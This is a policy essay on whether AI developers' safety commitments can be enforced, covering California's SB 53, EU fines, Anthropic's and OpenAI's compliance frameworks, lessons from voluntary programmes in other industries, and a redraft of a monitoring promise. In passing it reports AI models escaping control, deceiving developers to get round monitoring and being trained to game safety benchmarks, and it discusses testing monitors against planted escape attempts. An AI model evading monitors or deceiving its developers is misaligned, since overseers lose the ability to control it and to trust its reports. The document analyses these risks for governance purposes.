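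A company that faces penalties only for breaking its own framework can lower its risk by writing less in it. For instance, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. In December it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept the scaling policy voluntary.

The new document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It sorts model capabilities into tiers and describes Anthropic's approach to safeguards. Gallagher calls it "significantly thinner" than the scaling policy and finds that it attaches no binding safeguards to the tiers. Anthropic's promise to pause was still in force for the first eight weeks of 2026, but the legal duty to comply didn't cover it because it was in the voluntary document.

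Anthropic has given three reasons for the split. It wants the scaling policy to focus on its most important measures "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats, which are far worse than the 50 casualties at which California's definition starts. Finally, Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to reflect what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

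These are good reasons to have two documents, but they don't explain why the legal one should lack firm safeguards. Anthropic could have copied in the protections it already applied to its models. In announcing the compliance framework, Anthropic wrote that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, it openly abandoned the pause commitment. SB 53 would have allowed this even if the scaling policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, because the company published the new text and its reasons on the same day. The choice of document would have mattered only if Anthropic had broken the promise before withdrawing it.

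OpenAI made a similar move on 28 May 2026, according to Marchetti in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*. The Midas Project's complaint in February had treated the Preparedness Framework as the policy that SB 53 made binding. OpenAI now designates its Frontier Governance Framework as that policy, and describes it as designed to meet "the baseline legal requirements". Its definition of the top tier of hacking ability closely follows the "Critical" threshold in the Preparedness Framework, but it omits the promise to halt development. It also omits the clause on misalignment safeguards that caused the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and promises "appropriate" safeguards instead.

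The document does contain some firm commitments. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it will record why it considers the risk acceptable and what could undermine that conclusion. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable. If the February dispute happened again, the company could answer that the disputed clause is in its voluntary policy, so California cannot fine it for breaking the clause.

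However, SB 53 bans materially false statements about a developer's "management of catastrophic risk", wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic announced that it was applying a safeguard from its scaling policy and knew that it wasn't, the attorney general could seek a penalty even if its compliance framework never mentioned the safeguard.

The laws have also led some companies to write more. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Its graders also thought the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. Legal duties may therefore raise the standard for companies that had promised little, while those that had promised a lot keep their strictest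 terms out of the legal document.

Developers have a respectable argument for promising less. Holden Karnofsky, writing in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, worries that staff who think a rigid commitment is unreasonable will satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose. A fine could make that worse, and it would add to the pressure he described to declare that a model lacks dangerous abilities. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. That is persuasive when the weaker document describes what the company will do, but less so when the company advertises a stronger policy to customers and is legally bound only by the weaker one.

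### Is $1 million enough to deter a breach?

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain exceeds the penalty it expects to pay. The penalty deters it only if

*p × n × F > G*

where *p* is the probability of having to pay, *n* the number of violations, *F* the penalty for each and *G* the gain from the breach.

Under SB 53, *F* is at most $1 million. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million in about ten and a half minutes.

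The gain from a breach may be much smaller than the developer's revenue. Suppose applying a promised safeguard would delay a release by a week, and the delay would cost OpenAI 1% of that week's revenue, or about $9.6 million. If OpenAI expected a 25% chance of paying the full $1 million penalty for one violation, the expected cost of breaking the promise would be $250,000. Even if it were certain to pay, breaking the promise would save it $8.6 million.

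The result depends heavily on how a court counts violations, because SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation. If each day without the safeguard were a separate violation, a 90-day breach could cost up to $90 million. With the same 25% chance of paying, the expected cost would be $22.5 million, enough to deter the breach. If the court instead counted one violation for each model, the expected cost would be too low to deter it.

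The EU's maximum fine is far larger. At 3% of annual turnover, it would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover, and less than a 1% chance of paying that would be enough to outweigh a gain of $9.6 million. But the Commission would have to set a proportionate fine, which might be far below the maximum for a safeguard that was missing for a week.

California also has trouble raising *p*. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Public disclosures can be incomplete. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it acknowledged to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI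 over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

SB 53's whistleblower protections should help, but they cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer cannot punish these employees for reporting a violation to the attorney general, and it must give them a way to report anonymously inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These employees are also the only people who can bring their own lawsuits under SB 53. An engineer on another team who notices that the monitors are off has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

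The formula leaves out consequences other than the fine. Delaware law prohibits directors from knowingly having a company break the law, even if that would be profitable, and a board that approves a departure from a framework covered by SB 53 may be doing that. This gives the company's lawyers a strong reason to object, even if the penalty is small.

A breach could also support a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful" business practices. SB 53 provides only for fines, but it expressly preserves existing remedies, and under the older law the attorney general can ask a judge to order the company to comply. Private plaintiffs who lost money might also sue under that law, although a court could decide that legislators meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general.

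### Should the law leave the content to developers?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, considers SB 53's restraint a strength. According to Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should lead. Ball opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but AiNews quotes him praising its successor, SB 53, for its "respect for technical reality".

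Recent experience supports him on technical thresholds. Anthropic revised its February definition of automated AI research twice within five months. If California had copied the original into a statute, the attorney general would have been enforcing a test that Anthropic had already abandoned. Under SB 53, a developer can correct a bad test without waiting for the legislature, and the corrected version becomes binding.

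There is also a political argument for requiring developers to follow their own policies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the more ambitious state proposals failed, while modest ones that follow industry practice became law. Karnofsky likewise thinks legislators find it much easier to require what developers already do. On this view, a stricter SB 53 might have been vetoed too, and safeguards that are now voluntary could later become the legal minimum.

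Ball's argument is weaker for rules about who makes decisions and who checks them, because those rules don't become obsolete with each new model. Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between ordinary and best practice in this area. The median framework scored 20% on risk governance, but one that combined the best features of every company's framework would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could borrow governance practices from other industries more easily than methods for analysing AI risk. A legislature could require some of those practices without setting technical thresholds. Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but she doesn't think companies should write their own either.

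### Where the laws stood in December 2026

In the ten months after the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, the complaint appears to have led to no penalty or lawsuit under SB 53. California did sue OpenAI in November, but under older laws.

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Property damage counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack fell outside the disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*,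 and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

On 21 August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

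Some people suspected OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI software company, as saying that the extra costs could create a "moat" against smaller rivals. OpenAI itself had told Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb such costs but young ones often could not. But California could spare most start-ups by limiting the new duties to companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

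The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and neither Newsom's office nor Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, answered Politico's questions about it. State officials have another opportunity soon, because by 1 January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers.

The federal government could override these state requirements. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed an attempt to do so through a defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Trump then ordered the FTC to explain how federal consumer protection law might override state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. The FTC's July 2026 proposal uses Colorado's law on AI discrimination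 as its main example. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that no court has tested the theory and that state rules on transparency and risk management could arguably coexist with it. The theory fits SB 53 poorly because that law requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, not to change a model's answers.

Congress is the bigger threat to SB 53. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks. In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026), OpenAI favors "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws become the model for a national one. Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless Congress replaces it with a rigorous federal system.

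SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress followed the White House's recommendation, California could no longer fine a developer for breaking its own framework, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance documents would be as voluntary as the policies the companies deliberately kept separate from them.

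## What happened to voluntary commitments in other industries?

Voluntary commitments in other industries have mostly achieved less than their sponsors promised, though a few have done well. American chemical companies that joined a safety programme cut pollution no faster than companies that stayed out, and European carmakers missed a target they had ten years to meet. Clothing brands in Bangladesh and American nuclear operators have better records. In both cases, outsiders could inspect the work, and companies that ignored the inspectors stood to lose money.

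### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980, and most did not distinguish one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

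The codes specified what companies should organise but set no pollution targets. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

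King and Lenox tested the programme with emissions figures that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They followed 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far the reported figure was above or below the prediction.

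King and Lenox compared rates of improvement between members and non-members of Responsible Care, adjusting for size, sector and earlier emissions. They adjusted for these differences because the companies that joined were already larger, better known and dirtier than their peers. This selection bias could distort a comparison in either direction. Comparing pollution levels would make Responsible Care look harmful because dirtier companies had joined, while comparing progress without these adjustments could make it look helpful because dirty plants tend to have cheap improvements left to make.

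On that comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. But few companies had joined or left since 1990, so this second test had little data. The study is weak evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement and fairly good evidence that it didn't speed it up. Members may also have appeared to pollute more partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

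Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large cut in its own pollution whether or not Responsible Care worked. King and Lenox suspect that membership acted as a "smoke screen" by making careless companies look like careful ones.

The association made certification by outside auditors mandatory from 2005. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. It dealt with selection bias by using instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a company joins but have no other connection to its emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant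 average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities either, though accidents are rare enough that a study could miss a modest improvement.

A likely explanation is that the auditors checked the wrong thing. According to Quality Digest, they certified that a company's management system matched one of two specifications. A plant can have excellent procedures on paper and still emit as much as before.

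### The European carmakers' pledge

The carmakers' promise was much more precise. In March 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA), whose members included BMW, Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, promised the European Commission that its new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, down from 186 grams in 1995. According to DieselNet's *EU*, a summary of the agreements, ACEA also set an interim target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003 and slightly beat it.

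Progress then nearly stopped, with the average falling by only about three grams between 2003 and 2006. The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) reports a 2008 average of 153.3 grams. ACEA had delivered about 70% of the cut it promised. Japanese and Korean carmakers, who had made the same promise for 2009, missed by two or three grams.

The target applied to ACEA's members collectively, and no company had promised a figure for itself. A carmaker that built lighter, less powerful cars would bear the whole cost of doing so, even though rivals that had done nothing would share the credit. The EU's replacement, adopted in 2009, gave each manufacturer its own limit and charged it for exceeding it. The International Energy Agency's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars* lists the overall average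 as 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015.

It is hard to say how much the pledge achieved, because the signatories of the three agreements sold about 90% of the EU's new cars and researchers had almost no other carmakers to compare them with. The Commission itself concluded that the pledge had delivered some reductions but not the target, according to the Zemo Partnership's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force*. In *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), the campaign group Transport & Environment attributes the fuel-saving models of 2008 to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new car taxes. If that is right, the pledge deserves little credit for the late progress, though its annual monitoring made the failure impossible to hide.

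### England's Responsibility Deal

In March 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies and other organisations in England signed pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. The health secretary, Andrew Lansley, expected it to achieve more than legislation, faster and at lower cost. Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the deal. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, publicly withdrew their support for the alcohol pledges before the launch.

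Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, asked whether the alcohol pledges had made companies do anything new, which evaluators call additionality. Pairs of researchers read companies' plans for four pledges and judged whether each action resulted from the Deal. They took the plans at face value, which favoured the Deal. They judged that the Deal had probably brought about 11% of the 432 actions and possibly another 24%. The other 65% were already finished or under way. For instance, many companies promised to print health information on their labels, although the industry had agreed to do this in 2007 and had largely done it.

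A pledge to cut the amount of alcohol on sale did better, with 36% of actions probably due to the Deal and 43% possibly. But most companies that reported measurable progress had launched or promoted weaker drinks, and few had weakened an existing one. A new low-alcohol beer reduces how much alcohol people drink only if they buy it in place of a stronger one.

Results in other areas were similar. A later paper with the same main title, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues' *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (2018), reports that the Deal may have prompted 26% of actions on food, 15% on physical activity and 7% on health at work. One business informant thought that "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway". The White House scores for AI companies also included credit for some projects already under way.

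Salt is a useful comparison because Britain had already tried a different voluntary scheme. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* describes how a government food agency set salt targets for 85 types of food and tracked the results through national urine surveys. Average salt intake fell from 9.5 to 8.1 grams a day between 2001 and 2011, according to *Estimated reductions in cardiovascular and gastric cancer disease burden through salt policies*. The Responsibility Deal then gave food companies more freedom to set and monitor their own targets.

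Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, found that the yearly decline in salt intake slowed after 2011, from 0.20 to 0.11 grams a day among men and from 0.12 to 0.07 among women. They estimated that the slowdown had caused about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease by 2018. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought salt reduction had stalled partly because people dislike unsalted food. That objection is fair, since the easiest cuts usually come first and progress might have slowed under any scheme. Still, both schemes were voluntary, and intake fell faster under the one with independent targets.

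### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, which is unrelated to the White House Accord. Joining was voluntary, but brands that signed accepted contractual duties. They had to make their suppliers admit independent engineers and fix the problems the engineers found, and ensure that factories could afford the work. If a brand failed to do this, the unions could take it to binding arbitration, a private alternative to court.

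The Accord covered 2.5 million workers, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*. Its engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories. By the Accord's own count, those factories had fixed over four-fifths of the hazards found in the first inspections when the original agreement ended in 2018, though many repairs were late.

In 2016, the unions brought two arbitration cases alleging that two brands had not made their factories fix hazards in time. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that the tribunal ruled the claims admissible in September 2017 and planned a hearing for March 2018. Both brands settled before the hearing, so the tribunal never decided whether either had broken its promise. It kept the brands' names confidential. IndustriALL reported that one brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150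 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers.

Unlike the workers who sued Wal-Mart over its code of conduct, these workers' representatives had received a promise from the brands. But arbitration may not explain the repairs. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies ran a parallel programme that gave unions no right to take them to arbitration, and it also reported that factories had repaired most of their hazards by 2018. Both programmes sent in engineers, published results and cut off orders to factories that refused to cooperate. Inspections and the threat of lost business probably persuaded the factories to make repairs, while arbitration gave the unions a way to enforce the brands' commitments.

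### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for the oil industry and described how it worked around 2010. A team of about 20 people inspected each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loan from the industry, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. Each inspection took five or six weeks, two of them at the plant.

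INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in private and showed them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Embarrassment was one penalty, but a plant's rating also affects its insurance premium and coverage, according to a presentation that CSIS published. INPO keeps its grades from the public but reports serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. By the time of their study, King and Lenox had found two cases in which INPO gave the NRC its assessment, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of them. When some members resisted INPO in its first five years, the industry's senior executives gave it more authority.

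*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and cites 1998 research that credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. These improvements are hard to attribute to INPO because every American nuclear utility belongs to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and because the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The lack of another such accident proves little, since serious accidents are rare anyway. INPO's work was also unusually good for business, because recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

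### Which companies follow through?

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. In earlier work, summarised in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), they had found that facilities that made this commitment went on to have fewer abnormal toxic releases on average. They found this benefit at facilities with clean records, but no evidence of it at those with bad ones. Meanwhile, EPA regulators had relaxed their scrutiny of facilities that promised to police themselves.

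In their 2010 paper, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had signed up under an explicit threat of penalties. Ruvinsky sums this up in *Virtue or Else* as regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists". Short and Toffel nevertheless concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement, because the companies with the worst histories were the least likely to follow through.

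### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

The table compares the five programmes.

| Programme | What companies promised | Who checked | What a company risked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Management practices | The company itself | Expulsion, which never happened | Members improved no faster than others |
| Carmakers' pledge | 140 g/km on average, as a group | The Commission and ACEA | Regulation of the whole industry | About 70% of the promised cut |
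| Responsibility Deal, alcohol | Mainly information for customers | The company itself | Nothing | 65% of actions already done or under way |
| Bangladesh Accord | Inspections and timely repairs | Independent engineers | Arbitration | Most hazards repaired |
| INPO | To meet INPO's operating standards | INPO staff and rival operators | Higher premiums or action by the NRC | Fewer unexpected shutdowns |

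Measurable terms mattered less than one might expect. The carmakers had the clearest numerical target and missed it, while INPO avoids checklists and relies on experienced inspectors' judgement. Outside inspection wasn't enough either, given what happened when Responsible Care added it. The two stronger programmes combined inspection of the actual hazard with consequences for the individual company. Five well-known cases can't establish a rule, but Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on King's research, gives a similar list: outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules.

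Carmakers' carbon dioxide emissions could be measured in grams, using an official test that stayed much the same for a decade. Dangerous AI capabilities have no comparable unit, which makes thresholds like Anthropic's for automated AI research hard to define precisely. A developer can promise a procedure that is easier to check, such as hiring an auditor by a certain date, but Responsible Care's audits of procedures had no visible effect on pollution. Fixed tests can also be gamed. Carmakers learned to tune their cars to the laboratory cycle, and the gap between official and real emissions widened. A developer could similarly train a model to do well on a safety benchmark without making it much safer.

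**Outside inspection.** An AI version of INPO would send OpenAI engineers into Anthropic for two weeks to read its logs and training code. Utilities could tolerate this kind of inspection because most of them did not compete for customers. AI developers do compete, and much of what an inspector would need to see is a trade secret. Independent evaluators such as METR avoid that problem, but Anthropic kept the right to veto METR's published review, whereas a utility can't veto its INPO grade. A two-year inspection cycle could also allow a developer to release several generations of models between visits.

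**Sanctions.** King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another, which is one reason Responsible Care was so lenient with its members. Insurers can punish companies instead, but American law requires nuclear operators, and not AI developers, to carry insurance. Anthropic has warned investors that the insurance industry may be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. Contracts are easier to apply to AI, since the Bangladesh Accord needed no new statute. But the Accord did need unions that could speak for the people in danger, and no organisation represents everyone an AI system might harm.

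**A credible threat of regulation.** The National Commission gives two examples of what can happen when the government steps back. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, and in 2008 its chairman ended it as "fundamentally flawed". Power companies managed toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan after the EPA declined to regulate it, until a dam in Tennessee collapsed in 2008 and released more than a billion gallons. California and the EU already regulate AI developers, but the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws. Short and Toffel's results suggest that regular government inspections would do more than another threat of regulation, but no American agency has a standing duty to inspect AI developers as the NRC inspects reactors.

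**Few free riders.** This condition looks the most promising for AI, because fewer companies build frontier models in the United States than ran nuclear plants when INPO began. But anyone can download an open model from a developer that has promised nothing, including several in China, whereas a reactor stays where its owner builds it and can't run without a licence. Nuclear operators also had a strong reason to police one another, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. An AI developer might suffer from a rival's disaster in the same way, or it might gain the rival's customers.

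INPO itself now has trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho found that only one of the nine start-ups in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was "too early" to commit fully to INPO's framework before knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

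## How could a commitment be written so that it can be enforced?

A developer can write an enforceable commitment if it gives up the final say over what the text means and the freedom to change it at short notice, both of which developers usually keep. More exact wording also helps, mostly because it leaves less to argue about.

### Redrafting "robust internal controls"

In the 2026 White House Accord, six companies promised "robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models". Suppose one of them wanted to turn the monitoring part into a promise that outsiders could enforce. The table adds one element at a time to the original wording. The numbers are invented.

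| Element | Wording added | What it gains | What it costs the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defined duty | "We will run an automated monitor on everything our AI agents do on our systems, including during tests" | Switching the monitor off for a test is plainly a breach | Computing power, and the freedom to exempt awkward experiments |
| Measurable test | "It must catch at least 95 of 100 planted escape attempts and flag at most 1% of ordinary tasks" | A trial can settle an argument about quality | Testing fees, and the risk of failing by bad luck |
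| Date | "from 31 January 2027, with a new test every three months" | Lateness is easy to prove | Engineers may have to rush |
| Named interpreter | "Three people with no financial ties to us will settle disputes about this text within 14 days and publish their reasons" | An answer before a release | The final word, and up to two weeks |
| Notice and reasons | "We will publish any weakening, with reasons, 60 days before it takes effect" | People can object while the old text still applies | Two months under a rule it may think is wrong |
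| Consequence | "If the panel finds a breach, we will stop using the affected agents until we fix it and pay $1 million for each day it lasted" | A breach is expensive even if nobody was hurt | Money and lost work |

The words "including during tests" matter because OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A company in that position could argue that its controls were robust overall, but it would have broken the redrafted promise. The redraft is narrower, though, because "robust internal controls" might cover a safeguard nobody has thought of yet, and a duty to run one kind of monitor doesn't. The company can keep the broader coverage by promising "robust internal controls, including at least the following", followed by the specific duties.

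The measurable test follows the British government's advice that thresholds should be specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has met them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes this advice with approval. Chance can still make the result misleading. A monitor that catches 90% of escape attempts on average has about a 6% chance of catching 95 or more in a trial of 100. If the company can repeat the trial until the monitor passes, that chance rises to about 45% over ten trials, so the commitment has to limit retests. A monitor that catches exactly 95% on average would fail about 38% of the time, so a careful company would need to build a better monitor than it had promised. The limit on false alarms prevents a monitor from passing by flagging everything.

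The interpreter clause should require the company to follow the stricter reading during the 14 days before the panel decides. Otherwise, the company could release a model under its own reading before the panel rejected that reading. The notice clause needs exceptions. A company should be able to tighten a safeguard immediately, and if a safeguard turns out to be dangerous, the panel could let the company drop it at once.

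The consequence clause could give staff a reason to hide breaches. A company could reduce this problem by halving the payment for breaches it reports itself. Holden Karnofsky has described pressure to find that a model is below a threshold, and the clause would add to it. The company could reduce that pressure by having outsiders run the test.

Even with all six elements, a commitment published on a company's web page is not yet a contract. The company could make it one by, for example, signing it with a nonprofit monitor that agrees to watch for breaches in return.

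### Rules and standards

The legal economist Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards* explains when this kind of precision is worthwhile. A rule's content is mostly set before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, gets its content afterwards, when a court decides whether the driver went too fast. Rules take more work to write because someone must first study roads and accidents, while standards take more work to apply because drivers must guess what a court will think and the court must then decide.

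The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the question will come up. A rule is cheaper overall if

*n × s > d*

where *n* is the number of times people have to apply the text, *s* is what a rule saves each time and *d* is the extra cost of writing it. If a precise monitoring clause cost $2 million more to write than a vague one, and saved $100,000 in advice and argument each time, it would pay for itself after 20 uses. Developers run agents every day, so they should write monitoring duties as rules. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival close to AGI would apply once at most. It would have been a waste in 2018 to specify every kind of project that might qualify, and a standard was the sensible choice.

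Kaplow assumes that someone will eventually apply the standard. With most voluntary commitments, only the company that wrote the commitment does, so a company that writes "robust" avoids the work of drafting a rule and never has to argue seriously about what the word means. If the commitment names someone else to interpret it, the company has to defend its reading each time and may prefer to be clearer at the start. Publishing the interpreter's decisions would also make the standard more precise over time. For example, if a panel ruled that monitoring that excludes tests isn't robust, everyone would know that "robust" monitoring has to include them.

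### When is vagueness justified?

Developers have good reasons to avoid precise rules about dangerous capabilities. Their tests are unreliable, and a model can pass every test on a fixed list yet be dangerous in a way nobody tested for. Anthropic has repeatedly had to redefine its threshold for automated AI research, which suggests that an exact definition written in 2023 would have been wrong. A company that published the signs of escape it monitors for would also tell attackers, and perhaps its own models, what to avoid.

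None of these reasons applies to who decides, when a report is due or how much notice the company gives before a change, because the company knows those things when it writes the promise. If it still writes "appropriate" or "timely" there, the most likely explanation is that it wants to be able to avoid keeping the promise.

The need for secrecy also justifies less vague wording than companies often suggest. A developer can put the sensitive details in a confidential annex, give a copy to an auditor and publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the document. This keeps the annex secret while letting outsiders check later that the company didn't rewrite it after a breach.

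A fair test of any remaining vague word is whether the company would let somebody else interpret it. If a commitment uses "robust" because nobody can predict what good controls will look like in two years, a panel of engineers can apply the word then. Uncertainty about technology doesn't explain why a company would insist on both the vague word and the final say over its meaning. The company might answer that outsiders would misunderstand its systems or be hostile to it, and sometimes that will be true. But it could then help choose the panel, as parties to an arbitration do, and list a few cases today that it would accept as clear breaches.

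### Who would interpret the text and act on a breach?

Reformers have suggested several institutions that could interpret and enforce commitments. They differ in who decides what the text means and who can act on a breach.

| Option | Who interprets the commitment | Who can act on a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent auditor | The auditor, using criteria that the company or a law supplies | Whoever receives the report, such as the board, customers or a regulator |
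| Licensed private regulator | The regulator, within goals the government sets | The regulator; the government can withdraw its licence |
| Separate standards body | The body defines the terms, and auditors and courts apply them | A public agency, as in accounting |
| Arbitration open to outsiders | The arbitrators | Anyone the text allows to bring a claim |
| Forfeiture of money or votes | A decision-maker named in advance | A trustee who holds the money, or the people who gain the votes |

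**Auditors.** Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to develop independent auditing of frontier developers. Gallagher supports that work but argues that auditing can't fix hollow standards. An auditor who checked Anthropic against its thin compliance document would probably find that it had complied. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from stricter rules on who may do it, but the question is a good one. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and the next year it collapsed in an accounting scandal.

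*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a randomised experiment, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories cut pollution. Under the Accord, each developer hires its own auditor. The six companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, although there may be too few qualified firms for random assignment to make much difference yet. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could help ease this shortage by committing to work with outside reviewers, because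 new organisations would then know they had a customer.

**Licensed regulators.** Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, and competing private regulators, licensed by the government, would work out the technical methods. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of them. A licensed regulator could update its tests much faster than a legislature could.

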